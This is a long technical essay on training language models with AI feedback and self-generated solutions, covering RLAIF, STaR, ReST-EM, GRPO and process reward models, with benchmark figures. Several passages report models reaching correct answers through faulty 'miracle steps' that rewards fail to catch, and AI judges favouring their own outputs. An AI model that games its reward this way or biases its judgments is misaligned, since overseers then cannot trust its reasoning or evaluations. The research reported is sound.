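| RLHF against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Models trained on AI labels performed about as well as those trained on human labels. In summarisation, correcting for length removed more than half of the advantage over the baseline for both methods. On a fourth dataset, excluded from the main comparison, neither method meaningfully beat the baseline after the same correction.

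In the harmless dialogue task, raters judged each reply separately and counted 88% of the RLAIF model's replies as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. This result is surprising if the human labels are the standard, because the AI judge agreed with them on only 72% of the harmlessness pairs, even with the best prompt. The human label was probably the worse guide in some of the disagreements. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, and Bai and colleagues suspected that its crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The Google paper doesn't test this explanation.

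Its other measurements also suggest that a reward model's agreement with human labels only loosely predicts how useful it is for training. The reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted 79.3% of unseen human preferences about summaries, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, yet the summarisers trained with them performed about equally well. A third reward model, trained on AI labels that the judge gave without reasoning first, reached 77.9% but produced a worse summariser than the 74.2% model did.

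Combining human and AI labels didn't improve on human labels alone. The model trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained only on human labels in the same experiment, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The paper's estimate of $0.06 per AI preference uses GPT-4's 2023 prices. An average comparison took 830 tokens of input and 61 of written reasoning, and the judge did it twice:

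2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.057.

Reading the prompt accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that cost. The judge labels each pair once, before reinforcement learning starts, so even a large judge adds a limited amount to the total cost.

### A judge no stronger than the model

PaLM 2 L is much larger than the model it helped to train, so the main comparison can't show whether a model can improve by learning from its own judgements. The Google team therefore repeated the summarisation experiment with PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the trained model, as the judge. Raters preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time, or 59% at equal length. With the larger judge, they preferred it 71% of the time, but the difference between 68% and 71% wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

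This small judge's choices matched human preferences on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L. Yet a reward model trained on its labels matched unseen human preferences 66.4% of the time. This may be because errors can cancel, as section two described, and a reward model fitted to thousands of noisy choices can average out some of the noise. The evidence is thin, however, because the 62.7% and 66.4% figures come from different sets of comparisons, and with PaLM 2 L as the judge, agreement fell from 78.0% for its labels to 74.2% for the reward model.

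The team also tried a variant without a reward model, called direct RLAIF. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is based on the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities:

s(y | x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10.

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to ratings of 7, 8 and 9, the score is 7.7, which the team then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. The method avoids a weakness of ordinary reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and become less reliable as training changes those answers. However, the judge has to process every answer sampled during training, so the researchers used PaLM 2 XS to limit the computation.

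With judges of the same size, raters preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to ordinary RLAIF's 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint, and raters preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time. The training reward used no larger model, answer key or human preference label. This contradicts the accuracy claim as applied to helpfulness, since the model became better than the one that wrote and judged its answers. It fits with sharpening, because the starting model could already write the better replies some of the time. The human raters were also judging which reply they liked, and a model can improve on that measure without solving anything it couldn't solve before.

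### Was the teacher simply too weak?

Another explanation for the gains from AI feedback is that the models first learned from poor examples. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open models first imitated GPT-3.5's answers and then learned from the stronger GPT-4's preferences. If GPT-4's answers are better, a model could imitate those directly and might not need the preferences.

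The researchers trained several open models on one set of user instructions in different ways. In the standard version, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the instructions and learned from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the model in training, which had given better results than pairing two of the model's own answers. GPT-4 also scored the finished models by comparing their answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

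Training on the preferences often raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But for every base model, imitating GPT-4's answers on all the instructions did as well or better. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the preference stage added little or nothing. Experiments with Claude in place of GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

To explain this, Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions ranked by quality. The teacher's choices centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Preference training gave each action a new probability proportional to

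π_s(a) · exp(r(a) / β),

where π_s(a) is the student's original probability of choosing action a, r(a) is the learned reward, and β controls how far the student can move. This is the same exponential reweighting that limits filtering. The student improved, but it had hardly ever sampled the best actions, so there were almost no labels to reinforce them, and imitating the teacher worked better. A smaller β would in theory let the student move further, but it would also magnify errors in the learned reward.

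Better exploration is only part of the answer. When the researchers trained Llama 7B on preferences between answers from the stronger Mistral 7B, its win rate rose from 45.0% to 47.6%. Mistral reached 68.5% when trained on Llama's answers, compared with 71.1% when trained on its own. The choice of base model mattered much more than which model generated the answers used in training.

The criticism has merit for the chatbots of 2023 and for anyone who can use a stronger model to write the answers. It also applies in part to Google's main experiment, which didn't include a model trained to imitate PaLM 2 L's own summaries. It can't explain the dialogue result, where the judge was the starting model and there was no stronger teacher to imitate. It also doesn't explain the harmlessness gains in Constitutional AI, where reinforcement learning improved on a model already trained on the revised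 replies.

The measurement may also be biased, because in the main experiments GPT-4 both wrote the answers to imitate and scored the results. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, imitation gets an advantage unrelated to quality. The preference-trained models also had an advantage, since they were trained directly on GPT-4's preferences. The size and direction of the net effect are therefore unclear, and human raters would have helped clarify them.

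Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to AI feedback for following instructions. They don't extend it to RLHF because people find it easier to choose between two detailed answers than to write one, while a language model can need more compute to compare two answers than to write one, since it has to process both. They also say that AI feedback could beat imitation if the samples include good enough answers and the labels are accurate, and that it may be a cheap way to train safe behaviour.

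### Order, length and family resemblance

The order of the two summaries had a large effect on the judges' choices in Google's study. When the researchers swapped the summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same position again in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 XS did so in 56% of pairs, almost always choosing the second. Averaging over both orders removes the systematic advantage of one position, but when position decides the choice both times, the average ends up near 0.5 and the label carries little information about quality.

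Prompting made less difference than the judge's size. Asking the judge to reason first raised its agreement with people on summaries by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the rest of the prompt. Worked examples did not improve agreement on summaries, and using eight of them lowered it from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the judge's verdicts over several sampled lines of reasoning also reduced agreement.

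The bias toward longer summaries is harder to attribute to AI judges alone. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and the RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the baseline. Reward models trained on human choices encouraged length almost as much as those trained on AI choices, and human raters then favored the summaries from both. Replacing human annotators with a model leaves this bias in place, so a trainer who wants to remove it has to control for length directly.

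A judge may also favour answers from itself or from related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, treat this bias as already known and extend its study to grading against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. They warn that it is especially harmful when models help to improve themselves. Like other systematic errors, it would accumulate over successive rounds of labels.

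Recent tests of particular models have found little self-preference. Anthropic asked Claude models to rate transcripts and checked whether the ratings rose when it told them Claude was the author. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the effect at under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It also reports measurable favouritism in the smaller Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.6 in between. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents and found that neither rated its own company's code more favourably.

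These results don't rule out a subtler form of the bias. Telling a judge who wrote a text tests only whether the author's name affects its judgment. A judge could ignore the name and still prefer phrasing and layout like its own, which would affect training even when it isn't told who wrote each text. The effect also depends on where the candidates come from. In Constitutional AI, the same model wrote both replies, so a bias towards that model couldn't decide between them. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, each pair compared the teacher's answer with the student's. With GPT-4 as both teacher and judge, a preference for its own writing would have pushed every comparison towards the teacher's answer.

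### Preferences are easier to learn from than reasoning

The Google judges agreed with human preferences at most 78.0% of the time on summaries, 72.1% on harmlessness and 69.1% on helpfulness. People agreed with one another on 73–77% of the summary pairs, so the AI judge seems to have been about as good as another person on summaries. The comparison is somewhat biased in the judge's favor, because the researchers tested it only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been confident.

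Agreement varies much more on reasoning tasks. In the *PRO-Step* audit, which compared two AI judges with each other, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.82 on answer steps but 0.12 on intermediate reasoning. The Google figures convert to a kappa of about 0.56 for summaries, 0.44 for harmlessness and 0.38 for helpfulness, given that guessing between two candidates yields 50% agreement. Because the models, tasks, years and types of comparison differ, only large differences between the two sets of figures are informative. Still, agreement on harmlessness is well below agreement on checkable answers and well above agreement on whether a reasoning step contributed anything.

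The harm from a wrong label also differs between chat and mathematics. When both chat replies are acceptable, choosing the slightly worse one does little harm. In mathematics, the harm depends on how hard the problem is. The judge in section two's example, which accepted 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, raised the share of correct solutions from 30% to 63%. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, only about 4% of the solutions it accepted would be correct. A judge accurate enough to noticeably improve a chatbot could therefore produce a training set for a hard problem in which almost every solution is wrong.

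In Bai and colleagues' work, a model could misdescribe what was wrong with a reply and still produce a safer one, because many different rewrites would have been improvements. By contrast, a solver that misidentifies the faulty step in a calculation may change a correct step and leave the error in place. If the correct answer is already known, checking against it catches some of these failures without relying on a model's judgment.

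## Solutions a model writes for itself: STaR and ReST-EM

An answer key is enough to turn a model's own attempts into training data. People still have to supply the problems and answers, but they don't have to write out thousands of solutions the way the GSM8K contractors did.

### STaR

The best-known early version is the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022). One round goes like this:

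1. The researchers show the model about ten worked examples, and it writes one solution to each training problem.
2. A program keeps the solutions whose final answers match the key.
3. Where the model failed, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask again. Solutions that now reach the answer join the training set, with the hint deleted.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything they kept.

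The fine-tuned model then writes the solutions for the next round. Fine-tuning starts from the original model each round, which limits overfitting. The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The tests included CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
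|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give only the answer | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with hints nearly matched a GPT-3 model thirty times as large, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR without hints also beat a GPT-J model fine-tuned only on answers, even though it learned from only about 70% of the CommonsenseQA training set and 25% of GSM8K. Some of that advantage may come from writing out steps during the test, which the answer-only model doesn't do.

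The arithmetic results are more direct evidence on whether a model can learn to solve problems it previously failed. At first, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and longer ones almost never. After 16 rounds with hints, it correctly added numbers of up to five digits 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. Without hints, GPT-J made little progress on sums of a given length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. Practice on short sums therefore made longer ones solvable, whereas the coverage claim assumes there is no such transfer between problems. Addition is a favourable case, however, because a longer sum only repeats the same procedure more times.

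The loop also needs some initial success. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't get started even on arithmetic.

### What hints can and cannot add

When the model is given the answer as a hint, it samples from p(solution | problem, answer) instead of p(solution | problem). Valid solutions may be far more common in this distribution, so hints can produce training examples for problems on which ordinary sampling would almost always fail. Hints also bring in outside information, since the answer comes from the answer key.

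The model still has to write the steps, but it can copy the answer it was given, so a correct final answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are sound. This mattered little on addition problems, because the written steps include every digit and carry, and faulty working rarely ended in the right total. Hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums to 32% in a single round. On GSM8K, hinted solutions covered only 0.5% of the training problems. The run with hints finished 0.6 percentage points higher, but it also had ten extra rounds.

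Hints don't help with proofs either. The problem already includes the statement to be proved, so there is no separate answer to reveal.

### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to Google's larger PaLM 2 models. In early trials, hints had led to many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning, so they left hints out and sampled repeatedly instead. The model wrote 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The researchers checked the programs with unit tests, kept at most ten correct solutions per problem from each dataset, and fine-tuned the base model on them.

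They called the method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something unobserved and fitting a model to the estimate. Here the unobserved part is the route to a correct answer. The sampling step gives each solution a weight proportional to

r(x, y) · p_t(y | x),

where p_t is the model after t rounds and the reward r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. This is the filtering formula from section two with w = r. The fitting step then finds the parameters θ that maximise

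E[ r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x) ],

averaged over problems and over solutions sampled from p_t. If both steps are exact, each round raises or preserves a lower bound on the log-probability of getting the training problems right. The guarantee doesn't extend to new problems.

On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. PaLM 2-L, the largest model, reached 41% on test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so sampling again from the improved model helped slightly more than drawing extra samples from the original. On APPS, a second round made test results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to a small problem set.

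Models trained on their own solutions did better than models trained on human ones. The main comparison was uneven because it allowed up to ten model-written solutions per problem but only one human solution. The researchers therefore took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once and trained on one solution to each, either human-written or picked at random from the model's correct ones. The model-written solutions still gave better results, possibly because they are closer to what the model would write anyway and so are easier to imitate. But this comparison leaves out the problems the model never solved, about a third of the MATH training problems, where a human solution can help most.

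Crowdworkers also preferred STaR's explanations to human-written ones for the same CommonsenseQA questions. Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get good explanations from paid annotators, and they don't take it as evidence of human-level reasoning.

### One round on 1,000 problems

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems 32 times each. It solves 400 of them in 90% of its attempts, 300 in half and 200 in 5%, and it never solves the other 100.

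| Problems | Success rate | Correct solutions | Share of kept data | With a cap of ten per problem | Share with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90% | 11,520 | 69% | 4,000 | 55% |
| 300 | 50% | 4,800 | 29% | about 3,000 | 41% |
| 200 | 5% | 320 | 2% | 320 | 4% |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The two hardest groups make up 30% of the problems but supply only 2% of the solutions, or 4% with the cap. Keeping one solution per problem would raise their share to about 19% but remove most of the variety in the data. About 39 of the 200 hard problems would still be missing because all 32 attempts at each of them failed.

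A second round can recover some of these. If training doubles the success rate on the hard group to 10%, the model will solve about 193 of the 200 at least once. The last group still contributes nothing unless training on other problems transfers to it.

The same drift appears in real training data. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found that self-generated solutions were shorter than the original ones and used more predictable wording, and that hard problems became rarer in the data. Singh and colleagues' results by difficulty are consistent with this drift. PaLM 2-L improved at every difficulty level, but it improved most on problems it had already solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

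### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Filtering discards wrong solutions, which could show a model what to avoid. Reinforcement learning can use them, but early experiments found little benefit. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared repeated filtering with PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning method for language models. They started from Llama 2 models they had fine-tuned on GSM8K's human solutions. Two rounds of filtering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 48%, where it levelled off. PPO with a reward for correct final answers reached 44%.

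Neither method explored much. Filtering raised pass@96 from 72% to 80%, but stopping the initial fine-tuning halfway had already given 76%. Much of the apparent gain in coverage therefore came from restoring variety that the longer fine-tuning had removed. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly drawing on what they had learned in pretraining, and that progress would depend on better exploration.

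The plateau turned out to be specific to training at that scale. DeepSeek trained a much larger base model with GRPO, using only rewards for correct answers and proper formatting (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The resulting model, R1-Zero, had no worked solutions to imitate during this training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training used about 5.3 million sampled solutions, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long, whereas Havrilla and colleagues' PPO runs had peaked after about 60,000. The rise in single-try accuracy doesn't settle whether the model learned to solve new problems, a question covered in the later section on pass@k.

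GRPO also reduces the dominance of easy problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 15 of 16 attempts and another in only one. Filtering keeps fifteen times as many solutions to the easy problem as to the hard one. Under GRPO, the single success on the hard problem has an advantage of about 3.9, and the fifteen successes on the easy one have about 0.26 each, so the positive advantages add up to the same total for both problems. If the model solves a problem in every attempt or in none, all the advantages are zero, and the rewards for that problem don't affect the update.

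DeepSeek still used filtering in two places. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for the final model, R1, the team first assembled a small set of better examples. They sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The team trained R1 on these examples first, then ran a round of reinforcement learning.

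The team then sampled several solutions per problem from the improved model and kept only the correct ones. Where a rule couldn't compare the answers, an earlier DeepSeek model judged whether a solution agreed with the reference answer, so the filter relied partly on AI feedback. The team also discarded solutions with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. The next round of fine-tuning used the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples that remained and about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks.

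Reinforcement learning had replaced filtering as the main way to improve reasoning, and researchers now used filtering to collect the results into a cleaner dataset. *EvolveSearch* (2025) alternates the two when training a model to search the web. After each stage of reinforcement learning, it keeps high-reward attempts, favours those with the most tool calls, and fine-tunes on them to produce a starting model for the next stage. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main baseline but criticises it for making a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

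Training still depends on problems with known answers. In *ReSI-Math*, published in November 2026, a program compares each final answer with the official one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. These rewards then serve as hidden labels for training a judge. DeepSeek excluded proofs from R1's mathematics training because their correctness is hard to determine. It had no test cases for many programming problems, so it had a model generate them, then screened them against submissions already known to be right or wrong. When no such reference exists, a reward model can choose which solutions to keep, though Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that published work documents the details poorly.

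### Right answers from wrong steps

All of these systems can reward bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer, and the risk is greatest on hard problems. In the example of 1,000 problems, suppose that one attempt in 50 reaches the right answer through invalid steps. Those attempts make up about 2% of the kept solutions to the easiest problems, but 40% of the kept solutions to problems with a 5% success rate. If the same rate holds for the 100 problems that the model can't solve with valid reasoning, they add 64 invalid solutions to the training set.

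In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of model solutions with labelled errors, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain a faulty step rises with problem difficulty, from 3.5% on the easiest of four problem sets to 32.2% on olympiad-level problems and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a model judge 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Of the 388 solutions with correct answers, 194 contained at least one step the judge marked wrong. It marked 18.2% of all the steps in those 388 solutions as wrong. About half the steps in the wrong-answer solutions were correct, so checking only the final answer also penalises good steps. The labels come from an AI judge, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and some of the wrong steps may have had no effect on the answer.

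*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how faulty solutions reach correct answers. Some generalise from a few cases without proof, or contain an error that happens not to affect the final answer. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears with no derivation after the working has gone wrong. The researchers asked a small model trained on final-answer rewards to answer problems without any working. The correct answer was among its 64 most probable guesses for 83% of the problems where it had produced miracle steps, and for 63% of those where its reasoning had other faults. This suggests that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining, though the evidence is only a correlation.

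Correct answers that rest on bad reasoning can greatly inflate measures of coverage. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the same model reached a correct answer on about 58% of AIME 2024 problems, but the figure fell to 26.7% when an AI judge also had to approve the reasoning. Stronger models of the time made such errors too. On 32 questions chosen because the small model's correct answers had all rested on bad reasoning, so did 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected this way, these figures are not suitable as estimates for ordinary problems.

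Lucky answers are especially common on multiple-choice questions. A random guess is right 20% of the time on CommonsenseQA. Some of the reasoning that STaR kept only asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question. R1's reinforcement learning data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, where a guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) recommends more options and more plausible wrong ones, so that faulty reasoning is more likely to end in a wrong answer.

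More random sampling can also produce more solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that it made GPT-J worse and its written arithmetic nonsensical. Singh and colleagues used similarly random sampling and got good results from PaLM 2. PaLM 2, the stronger model, probably found enough valid solutions to outweigh the faulty ones, but the two papers differ in too many ways to be sure.

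A model may not learn to solve a problem even if it repeatedly produces correct answers to it during training. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three small models with GRPO and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. At the end of training, the models still solved between 17% and 30% of these problems less than 10% of the time, even though they had produced some correct answers to them. Giving those answers more weight didn't help, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model. The reasoning behind the correct answers was often incoherent, and the updates they produced had little in common with those from other problems. A model that occasionally reaches the right answer may therefore not have found any reasoning it can learn from.

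One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Mang and colleagues had a stronger model write a marking scheme for each problem and trained a reward model to apply it, which cut miracle steps by 71%. Xie and colleagues went further and rewarded individual steps, which requires a way to label them without paying annotators.

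## Step labels without annotators: Math-Shepherd

Researchers set out to replace the human labels in PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of 800,000 step labels. Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were technically valid but misleading or unpromising. The team used labels only up to the first wrong step, so when a solution's answer is wrong, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake to the outcome label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that later steps inherit an error, so it is unclear whether valid algebra applied to a wrong number counts as correct.

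Annotators' time was expensive, so the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. The model had misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. About 95% of the data came from this kind of selection, according to the survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). In a simulation with the large reward model standing in for the annotators, selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The finished reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems.

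### Finishing the solution from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotator with an answer key and a second model, the completer. The completer reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, then finishes the solution N times. These continuations are called rollouts. The step gets one of two labels:

hard label = 1 if at least one of the N final answers is correct, otherwise 0

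soft label = (number of correct final answers) / N

The answer to the mask problem from section one is 12. If a solution begins by finding that Tyrion uses six masks a day, and seven of eight rollouts from that step reach 12, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.875. If the solution begins with five masks a day and all eight rollouts end in 10, both labels are 0. But the step that multiplies by two because "there are 2 days in a day" already gives 12, so nearly every rollout from it will also end in 12, and the step will count as correct. Rollout labels can therefore miss the same faulty reasoning that outcome labels miss.

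To build its training set, Math-Shepherd sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two small models and removed duplicates, which left about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer was LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and it finished each solution eight times from every step. Math-Shepherd then trained a process reward model, which scores each step, on the hard labels. Each solution's score was the lowest of its step scores.

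The researchers used this reward model to choose among 256 solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On MATH, it chose a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for a reward model trained on outcome labels and 39.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, where the lead over outcome labels was smaller, the figures were 93.2%, 91.8% and 88.0%. Reinforcement learning with a reward from the model after every step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With outcome rewards, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Both reward models depended on the same answer key, so checking rollouts against it gave a more useful training signal than checking each solution once.

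On MATH, the reward model trained on rollout labels even beat one trained on PRM800K, though not necessarily because its labels were more accurate. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large, and that the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4 and differ from those of the Llama models they tested.

A weak completer can label data for stronger models. Math-Shepherd used a completer with 7 billion parameters to label training data for reward models with 34 and 70 billion. The reward model still has to be strong enough. When Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to check the 70-billion-parameter generator's solutions, it did worse than a majority vote.

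### Searching for the first error

Running eight rollouts from every step of 440,000 solutions takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the amount with a method called OmegaPRM, which starts with a binary search for the first error in a wrong solution. If any rollout from the midpoint succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes four rounds of eight rollouts, or 32 rollouts instead of 128.

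OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree, so it can search a failed rollout next. It favours failures that branch off from steps where most rollouts succeed, because these failures contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled steps, compared with 200,000 for the step-by-step method. Binary search gives only about a fourfold saving in the 16-piece example, so most of the 75-fold gain probably came from reusing rollouts.

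Luo and colleagues report that their reward model helped raise Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from majority voting over 64 solutions, which reached 67.2% without the reward model. Weighting the votes by the model's scores added 2.2 points. Weighting them with a reward model trained on PRM800K instead reached 67.6%.

Binary search also makes labelling errors more serious. If one rollout from the midpoint reaches the correct answer despite an earlier mistake, the search continues among later steps and misses the real error.

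### How the completer's ability affects the label

A rollout label depends on the completer's ability as well as on the step. Suppose a step is correct but the rest of the problem is hard, and the completer reaches the right answer only 2% of the time. All eight rollouts fail with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, in which case the step is marked wrong. Suppose instead that a step is wrong but easy to repair, and the completer reaches the right answer 30% of the time. At least one of eight rollouts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, in which case the step is marked right.

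| Mislabelled step | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step marked wrong (2% of rollouts succeed) | 92% | 85% | 27% |
| Wrong step marked right (30% of rollouts succeed) | 76% | 94% | over 99% |

Extra rollouts reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Soft labels don't solve the problem either, because with enough rollouts they settle at 0.02 for the correct step and 0.30 for the wrong one, which ranks the wrong step higher.

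Wang and colleagues saw part of this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four rollouts but less accurate with more rollouts, because more wrong steps were then labelled as right. Completers that were larger or had trained on the same questions gave better labels. GSM8K is also the easy case, because a capable completer seldom fails from a correct step.

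### Rollouts, AI judges and people compared

Alibaba's Qwen team built *ProcessBench* to test whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open models, to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training, who also had reference solutions, marked the earliest error or judged the whole solution correct. Three annotators, out of at most five, had to agree on each label. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because annotators did not agree, so the test leaves out many of the most debatable cases. Models are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of their accuracy at locating the first error in faulty solutions and their accuracy at recognising fully correct ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

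The same team then used the test to compare sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on rollout labels, on labels from an AI judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model) and on PRM800K. The last column of the table shows how often the reward model chose a correct answer from eight solutions, averaged over seven other test sets.

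| Source of step labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Wang and colleagues' data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

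Rollout labels were the best of the three on school arithmetic and the worst on olympiad problems, as one would expect if the completer's failures are the cause. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on the Qwen team's rollouts recognised only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions as correct, compared with 86.3% for the model trained on human labels. The model trained on Wang and colleagues' data approved 95% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 4% of the faulty ones.

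Training on the human labels gave the best average results with the least data, even though those labels covered only MATH problems. The comparison may favour them a little, since ProcessBench also measures agreement with human annotators.

The models ranked differently when they were used to choose the best of eight solutions. The model trained on the larger set of rollout labels came first and the one trained on human labels came third, but the differences were small and none of the four models beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. This measure counts only final answers, so a reward model loses points for rejecting a right answer that rests on a faulty step. ProcessBench includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and faulty steps. The model trained on Wang and colleagues' data found the error in 1.2% of them, and the PRM800K model found it in 28.2%. The original Math-Shepherd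 results also counted only final answers, so they couldn't show how well its labels identified bad reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the AI judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data passed the filter, and a model trained on that portion found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team also tried requiring more than one successful rollout before marking a step correct, but results got worse each time they raised the threshold. This suggests that, in their data, marking correct steps wrong did more harm than marking wrong steps correct.

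The team's released 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge that helped label its data scores only 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly, even with a majority vote over eight attempts. This is a counterexample to section two's claim that a trained model is no better than the labels it learned from. Rollouts and judges make different mistakes, so keeping only the labels they agree on removes many errors from both. The rollouts also added information from the answer key. The model trained on the judge's labels alone scored 46.5, well below the judge.

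### Newer results on locating the first error

Models prompted to check each step soon overtook specialised reward models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, compared with 78.3 for the Qwen team's largest reward model. *Hard2Verify*, a later and harder test, uses 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for more than a short final answer. When asked to find the first error, as in ProcessBench, the Qwen reward model scored 37.3 and GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker checkers failed mainly by marking almost every step correct.

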